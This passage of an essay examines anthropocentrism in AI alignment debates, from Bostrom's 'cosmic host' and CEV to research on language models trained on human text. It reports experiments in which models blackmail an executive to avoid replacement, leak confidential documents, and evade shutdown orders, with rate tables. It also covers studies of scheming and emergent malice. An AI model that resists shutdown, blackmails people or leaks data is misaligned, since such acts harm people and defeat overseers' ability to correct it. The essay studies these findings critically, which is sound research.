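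Extrapolating a squirrel's values means asking what it would want if it knew more and thought faster, and Moret admits that we have no idea what the answer would look like. Wolfe complains that even people who defend animals often value them for their resemblance to humans, and a squirrel that could reflect on its values would be much more like us. It might be better to protect the squirrel's present interest in food and safety than to act on what this hypothetical squirrel would want.

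Bostrom and Yudkowsky think nonhumans can matter morally too. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom calls speciesism unacceptable and supports the well-being of all sentience, including animals, extraterrestrials and "artificial intellects". The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 contains a similar commitment. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of neurons or silicon. Bostrom has also written with Carl Shulman about AIs that might have moral status and political rights, and thinks people urgently need to work out how to live alongside them.

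These principles answer the accusation that the two men care only about their own species, but they don't settle who should have a say. Children matter as much as adults but can't vote, and most do reasonably well because adults love them. CEV would also leave animals and digital minds without a vote, but with less assurance that the voters love them.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom has since suggested that humans might not be entitled to decide alone. The draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that a "cosmic host" probably exists, meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These might be advanced civilisations elsewhere in an infinite universe, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom argues that if they share norms, we should build a superintelligence that respects those norms, and that focusing only on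 human and other earthly welfare may be "objectionable and unwise".

Bostrom gives several reasons for deference. The host might be able to reward or punish us. It might also know more about morality than we do, since its members would surpass us in nearly every other kind of knowledge. Courtesy might also require deference. Someone who shares a train compartment with people who want the window open has a reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. Bostrom adds that humans shouldn't insist on a voting system that seems fair to them, such as one vote for each civilisation, if the cosmic order uses another.

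The paper is hard to reconcile with the idea that Bostrom puts humanity at the centre of events. He even considers the possibility that the host consists mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such AIs tended to end up with the same goal, the host might prefer our attempt at alignment to fail. He doesn't endorse that outcome, and he thinks the host could equally prefer human values because they are easy to satisfy. Most people, for example, would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

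But Bostrom's cosmic citizens seem very human. They have norms, reputations and manners, and he explains our duties to them by comparing us to house guests and new immigrants. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the framework "rests on assumptions" about what advanced minds would want and whether they would come to think alike. Bostrom uses arguments from physics and simulation to support the existence of powerful beings, but no comparable argument supports the claim that they have manners. In trying to make his view less centered on humans, he may have projected more human traits onto these beings.

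The practical advice is also limited, because nobody knows what the host's norms are. Bostrom's suggestion that we be modest and cooperative is sound, but we could accept it for the sake of animals and future digital minds without believing in any host.

### Error or moral choice

Anthropocentrism can be a factual mistake about our place in the world or a moral view about whose interests count. CEV doesn't require the factual mistake. Yudkowsky thinks any statement about what matters comes from a human brain, including the statement that humans matter no more than anyone else. So even a programmer's reason for avoiding human values altogether would have to come from a human brain. The young Yudkowsky hoped a superintelligence would find the right values by itself, but he later gave up that hope.

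However, it doesn't follow that only humans should take part. The values come from human brains because humans are building the machine, but those values can be about anybody. A person can use human sympathy to decide that pigs deserve protection in their own right, much as a male legislature could decide to let women vote. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique on LessWrong, calls the choice of minds "totally arbitrary". That goes a little too far, since starting with living humans would help avoid fights and keep the procedure simple. But those practical reasons don't show that a pig's suffering counts for less.

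Moret is right that the designers can't leave this question to the machine. Before they can use a procedure to poll everyone on who should count, they must decide whom to poll. Giving humans the first say is therefore an open moral choice, and people who make it should defend it as one. It becomes an error if they think the procedure settled it.

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't depend on how people make this choice. Turning the Earth into paperclips would kill animals as well as people and destroy any digital minds the machine had no use for. The choice matters much more for what would count as success, because a future that people loved could still be terrible for billions of other beings.

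### Human control as a principle

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. The machine would carry out people's improved wishes at first, then give way to ordinary voting once they had grown wise enough. A self-described libertarian reader objected that it could coerce people in the meantime, and Yudkowsky agreed. So people would be in charge mainly in the sense that the machine would follow what it predicted they would want, which is not what people usually mean by being in charge of a government.

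Letting a machine carry out a task is different from letting it govern. A passenger in a driverless car gives up the steering but still chooses where to go, while people governed by a machine might lose that choice too.

People can defend human control for two different reasons. One is caution, because nobody can yet check whether a superintelligence has good goals, and one with bad goals might behave well until it was too late to stop it. This reason doesn't depend on human importance. It would apply equally if the builders were another species, and it would weaken if people found a reliable way to check. Yudkowsky's rule in 2004 was to trust nothing until you see that it "works better than you do".

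The other reason is that people should govern themselves even if a machine would do it better. Citizens of a badly run country can reasonably reject rule by a well-run empire without thinking they are cleverer than the emperor. This is a moral principle, so no improvement in the machine's abilities would refute it. Yudkowsky's complaint about the Culture novels rests on a similar idea, since their humans are safe and happy but no longer decide much that matters.

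Self-government justifies people's control over their own lives, but it is a much weaker defence of control over anyone else's. If some future AIs are conscious and have interests of their own, keeping humans in charge would also mean that one group rules another without its consent. Caution might still justify this for a time, as it justifies quarantine, but making it permanent would require a further argument.

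## Machines trained on human writing

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's best advice about an unfamiliar machine was to look at how people made it. Developers now train their most capable systems on human writing, including novels, news and arguments on web forums. When such a system behaves like a person, it may have learned the trait from that writing, so the observer is not necessarily imagining it.

Observers still get the impression of a mind behind fluent language when the language is not enough evidence of one. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, in which a developer deliberately gives a system a name, a voice or a habit of saying "I". Training on human text can also produce human-like traits, even if nobody intends it.

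### How a model learns from text

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers show a language model part of a document and adjust the model until it is good at predicting what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why this takes more than memory. A model can't reliably continue the worked solution to 347 × 28 unless it has learned how to multiply. In another of their examples, a model completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To write the lukewarm reference he gives her, the model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants.

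After pre-training, a model will continue almost any text in almost any voice. To turn it into an assistant, developers format the input as a conversation and have the model write the assistant's lines. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make those lines more helpful and less harmful.

Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, think a model first learns to simulate many people, fictional villains and AI systems, and that post-training mostly consists of selecting and refining one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, a user of Anthropic's model Claude is talking to something like a character in a story, and the model itself is more like the author.

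Their best evidence is the strange way that training spreads. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Nobody had trained it to do that. The persona account explains this as a change in the model's estimate of who the Assistant is. Suppose that 1 per cent of the characters it could play are malicious, that malicious characters put a flaw in the code half the time, and that honest ones do so by accident 1 per cent of the time. (These numbers are invented.) After one flawed answer, the probability that the character is malicious is

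(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34 per cent.

After two, the probability is about 96 per cent. If the user had asked for flawed code, honest and malicious characters would both have supplied it, so the probability would have stayed at 1 per cent. Real models behave similarly. When researchers rewrote the requests to ask openly for insecure code, the same answers no longer made the model broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues doubt that training is only updating of this kind, but the comparison predicts the result well.

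A Claude model that was running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about concealing a secret goal, and the model finished the sentence by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded a desire for paperclips. The model must have learned the goal from human writing about AI, and so ultimately from Bostrom's deliberately inhuman example or somebody's retelling of it.

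### Whether there is anything behind the character

A rival view compares the model to a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the model has its own goals and might stop playing the Assistant. At the other extreme is the view that the model is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a system trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

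The evidence is inconclusive. Outside conversations, models mostly still predict text as they did before post-training. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversational formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file. If the model had coherent aims of its own, it would presumably show some sign of them in such cases.

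A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues points the other way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. Claude had to continue the user's message rather than reply to it. In one version, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Before post-training, the same model had typically split its predictions about equally between the two. So the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

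Goals also don't have to come from characters. Programs have learned by trial and error to play Go better than any human, without human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues accept that much more trial-and-error training could give language models goals that don't come from any character. They did not notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased such training, but they don't know whether it will stay accurate.

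### What is left of the alien mind

We can't infer from the size of the space of possible minds which kind engineers will build, but training on human text makes human-like behaviour much more likely. Someone who predicts such behaviour in a language model therefore has evidence for it and isn't anthropomorphising in the pejorative sense. Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about the Assistant, though not about the model that produces it.

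Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a machine can do what people do without being like them inside. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they point out that Deep Blue did not enjoy chess or want to be the best at it. Losing those feelings would cripple a promising young player, but Deep Blue played well without them. They compare expecting a machine to need such feelings to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood. By the same reasoning, a machine might predict people by inhuman means, much as a detective can predict a murderer's next move without wanting to kill anyone.

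There is good reason not to infer human feelings from human-sounding text. But language models, unlike the chess computer Deep Blue, are trained to reproduce what people say about their hopes and disappointments. To predict a resentful letter, a language model needs some internal representation of resentment, which may also affect how it behaves as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite a study of models that became malicious after narrow training. The internal feature that most strongly controlled the malice also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. A detective who predicts what a murderer will do still has a separate personality, but it is unclear what a model has apart from its characters.

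Models make mistakes that people rarely make. Some have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 despite being good at much harder mathematics. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the model as author, not to any strangeness in the character it writes. Even so, such mistakes suggest that a model can have human-like habits while working quite differently from us.

A model with human-like habits may still be dangerous. If the persona account is right, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar human traits, such as the ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment that Marks and colleagues name. A language model could acquire the alpha-male psychology that Pinker described from training on text about alpha males. Marks and colleagues also think a model might portray the Assistant as resenting menial work it never agreed to, whether or not it feels anything, and might sabotage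 its developer as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares dismissed a similar prediction as anthropomorphic.

### Why models misbehave in tests

In some experiments, language models have blackmailed people or avoided being shut down. Researchers have offered three main explanations, which can be tested by changing different things.

| Explanation | What should change the behaviour | Bearing on Bostrom and Yudkowsky |
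|---|---|---|
| The model imitates stories about AI | Different training text | Writing about the danger may have contributed to it |
| The model reasons from a goal to the means | A different goal or obstacle | This is roughly the behaviour they predicted |
| The instructions were unclear | A plain statement of which instruction comes first | The behaviour may be only a misunderstanding |

An act can have more than one correct explanation. For example, a model might reason its way to blackmail because characters in stories reason that way.

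### A threat of replacement

Anthropic tested the explanation from goals and means in a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". Sixteen models from several developers each played an AI agent that handled email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive meant to replace it that day, and found information it could use to blackmail him. In another, it could leak confidential documents to a rival firm.

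The researchers separately varied whether the model had a goal, usually to serve American interests, that conflicted with the company's new plans, and whether the model faced replacement. Each figure below is the percentage of 100 runs in which the model took the harmful action.

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
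| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |

When there was neither a conflict nor a threat, no model blackmailed anyone and only one leaked documents, in a single run, so the harmful behaviour depended on the conflict or the threat. In their written reasoning, the models often noted that the act was unethical and then concluded that it was the best way to reach the goal.

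GPT-4.1's behaviour fits Bostrom's theory well. It misbehaved when doing so served its goal, and never when it only faced replacement. Claude Opus 4's behaviour fits less well. In the replacement-only condition, the new model had the same priorities and would perform better, according to the emails. A paperclip maximiser should welcome a successor that makes more paperclips, but Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86 of 100 runs. Sometimes models distrusted the emails' claims about the successor, which would be a reason of the kind Bostrom describes. At other times they wrote that self-preservation was critical, which looks more like a human attitude, or a fictional robot's, than a deduction from a goal. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

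Imitation might also explain why models in a University of California study acted to preserve other models, a behavior called "peer preservation" (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggested that the models might be following patterns in human data, since people protect their loved ones and even strangers.

Anthropic's scenarios were artificial. The researchers had repeatedly revised them to make two Claude models misbehave, and removed the harmless ways of reaching the goal. Anthropic knew of no such misbehaviour in real use. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that it was, and in 55.1 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was real. So the model wasn't resorting to blackmail only because it thought it was being tested, although the beliefs a model writes down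 may not drive its behaviour.

### An order to shut down

The evidence about unclear instructions comes from a different test, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on answering in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers said that the shutdown instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent.

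Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, suspected that it was unclear to the models which instruction took priority. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. They counted a run as compliance only if the model immediately took the step that would shut it down, so even trying to save its work first counted as a failure. Gemini complied 7 per cent of the time at first and 84 per cent when they warned it in advance that it must allow a shutdown. When they also said that this instruction took priority over the maths and explained how to carry it out, it complied every time, even when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The clearer instructions also worked every time on o3 and another OpenAI model.

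In another version, the shutdown order came after the model had submitted its answers. All three models obeyed without any clarification, much as LeCun had expected of Russell's coffee robot.

These results count strongly against an overriding drive to survive in these models, at least in this test, but less against reasoning from goals to means. Shutdown would have prevented the models from finishing their task, and they looked for a way around it. A defender of Bostrom can say that this is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and that the clearer instructions only gave the models a stronger reason to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things he finds on a walk, but he drops them when asked. A model might similarly prefer to finish its task unless somebody tells it to stop.

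If a model's goals come from its instructions, people can change its behaviour by adding limits in ordinary language. Such limits would not change a final goal of the kind Bostrom described. But people can't list every harmful shortcut in advance, and plain prohibitions reduced blackmail and leaks in Anthropic's test without stopping them. Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 fell from 96 to 37 per cent, and leaks from 96 to 75 per cent.

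Thorstad thinks none of this comes close to showing that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened humanity. Schlatter used a single task that involved no serious harm, and one model accounted for most of the resistance that persisted despite a clear instruction. Thorstad is right that the evidence falls far short. The tests are better evidence that the behaviour Bostrom predicted can occur than that it will occur when the stakes are highest.

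### Changing what models read

Testing imitation directly requires changing what a model learns from. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as the computer HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced important decisions. The AIs behaved badly in the documents given to one version and well in those given to the other.

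The researchers then asked each version to choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. One action was bad but always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The questions came in two sets, and the artificial documents covered situations like those in only one of them.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
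|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI eliminated about a third of the bad choices in the first set and nearly half in the second, so what people write about AI affects how these models answer. But the filtered version still made bad choices. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than adding bad ones, whose small effect did not carry over to new situations. A model that answered at random would choose badly half the time, so 51 per cent doesn't by itself show a preference for bad behaviour.

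The results were more mixed after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary version. But the version trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Some versions trained on the bad examples only near the end of pre-training still did worse than the ordinary one. All these models were far weaker than the leading systems, and their answers to questions about a situation may not show how they would act in it.

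Anthropic has since investigated why its own models resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and didn't prepare it to act as an agent. They think that in the blackmail scenario it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

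In one experiment, further training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of this material was about blackmail. Anthropic said the source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (*The Next Web*, May 2026).

The experiments do not establish this explanation. Aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin, and good stories might likewise improve a model whatever had made it misbehave. Anthropic also got good results without stories about AI. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on examples in which an AI refused to misbehave in similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also explained the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to about 3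 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. Under this explanation, the fault lies in other people's writing, but Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap in the company's training.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test. That is progress, but a perfect score on a well-known test is limited evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios and hardly ever used blackmail, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic says its checks can't rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

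### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

Researchers can read too much into such experiments, as psychologists once did with apes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers who had raised such animals almost as their own children recorded the most impressive moments and rarely asked how often such moments would happen by chance.

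The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, until he recorded and counted everything Nim signed. The trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumbled request for an orange. He seemed to have learned that if he kept signing, food would eventually arrive.

Summerfield and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar faults in the work on scheming. It relies too much on anecdotes and often lacks control conditions. Researchers rarely say in advance what would count as scheming, and they describe models as "pretending" or "willing" without enough evidence. In a famous story, GPT-4 deceived a worker it had hired online into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model.

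Summerfield and colleagues also argue that an alarming cover story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also say that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between them. A model that wavers between finishing its maths and shutting down may be doing the same thing. They would extend this doubt to the blackmail study, whose scenario left the model few other options. They compare models to actors, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

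An obvious objection is that AI models improve every few months, whereas chimpanzees' language did not. Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison fails on this point, and that researchers may sometimes need to publish early. Another objection is that even one bad case shows what a model is capable of. They respond that when a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out, nobody can tell whether it was cheating or a mistake until it happens repeatedly.

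The comparison with actors is weaker for AI agents, which may have real tools instead of props. An agent playing a ruthless employee may be able to send real emails, and if it sends a threat, it makes no difference to the victim whether the model was in character. On the persona account, users also normally deal with the character, so its traits are a good guide to what the system will do.

The criticism of methods is sound, though some of the experiments are less open to it than others. Anthropic's blackmail study included a control condition and measured how often each model misbehaved. Tice and colleagues changed the training text and compared the results, which is the kind of experiment Summerfield and colleagues asked for. These studies show that particular changes in a model's situation or training text make harmful choices more common, but not that a model has a lasting wish to deceive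 anyone.

### When a fear helps to produce what it describes

If stories about dangerous AI make AI more dangerous, a fear of AI that began as projection could still be well founded. People put their own ambition and resentment into fictional machines, and developers then train real machines on the fiction, which could give them the same traits. Similarly, a false rumour that a bank is failing can make customers withdraw their money until the bank does fail.

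If Chiang is right that Silicon Valley technologists imagined a dangerous AI in their own image, language models have been trained on their descriptions of it and may have learned to act like it. His explanation of the fear would then be a reason to take the fear more seriously.

This doesn't mean Bostrom and Yudkowsky should have kept quiet. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the version trained on examples of AI behaving well made far fewer bad choices than the version trained on almost nothing about AI, even though the first was also trained on all the usual frightening material. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it. A model trained on text that never mentions the danger may not recognise it, and people can't guard against it if nobody is allowed to describe it.

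Developers could instead give models better characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues point out that an AI needs some traits that are rare in people and in fiction, such as being comfortable with shutdown or able to work alongside many copies of itself. An ordinary nice person from a novel would be a poor example, since even nice people generally don't want to die.

Training a model on better stories has limits, too. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might learn to recite the principles in its training documents without acting on them. If the character a model plays is separate from the system that produces it, the stories may improve only the character. Developers also still reward models for getting results, which can teach them to work around obstacles regardless of what they have read. A model that reasons well about how to achieve a goal could find a reason to avoid being switched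 off without having heard of Bostrom.
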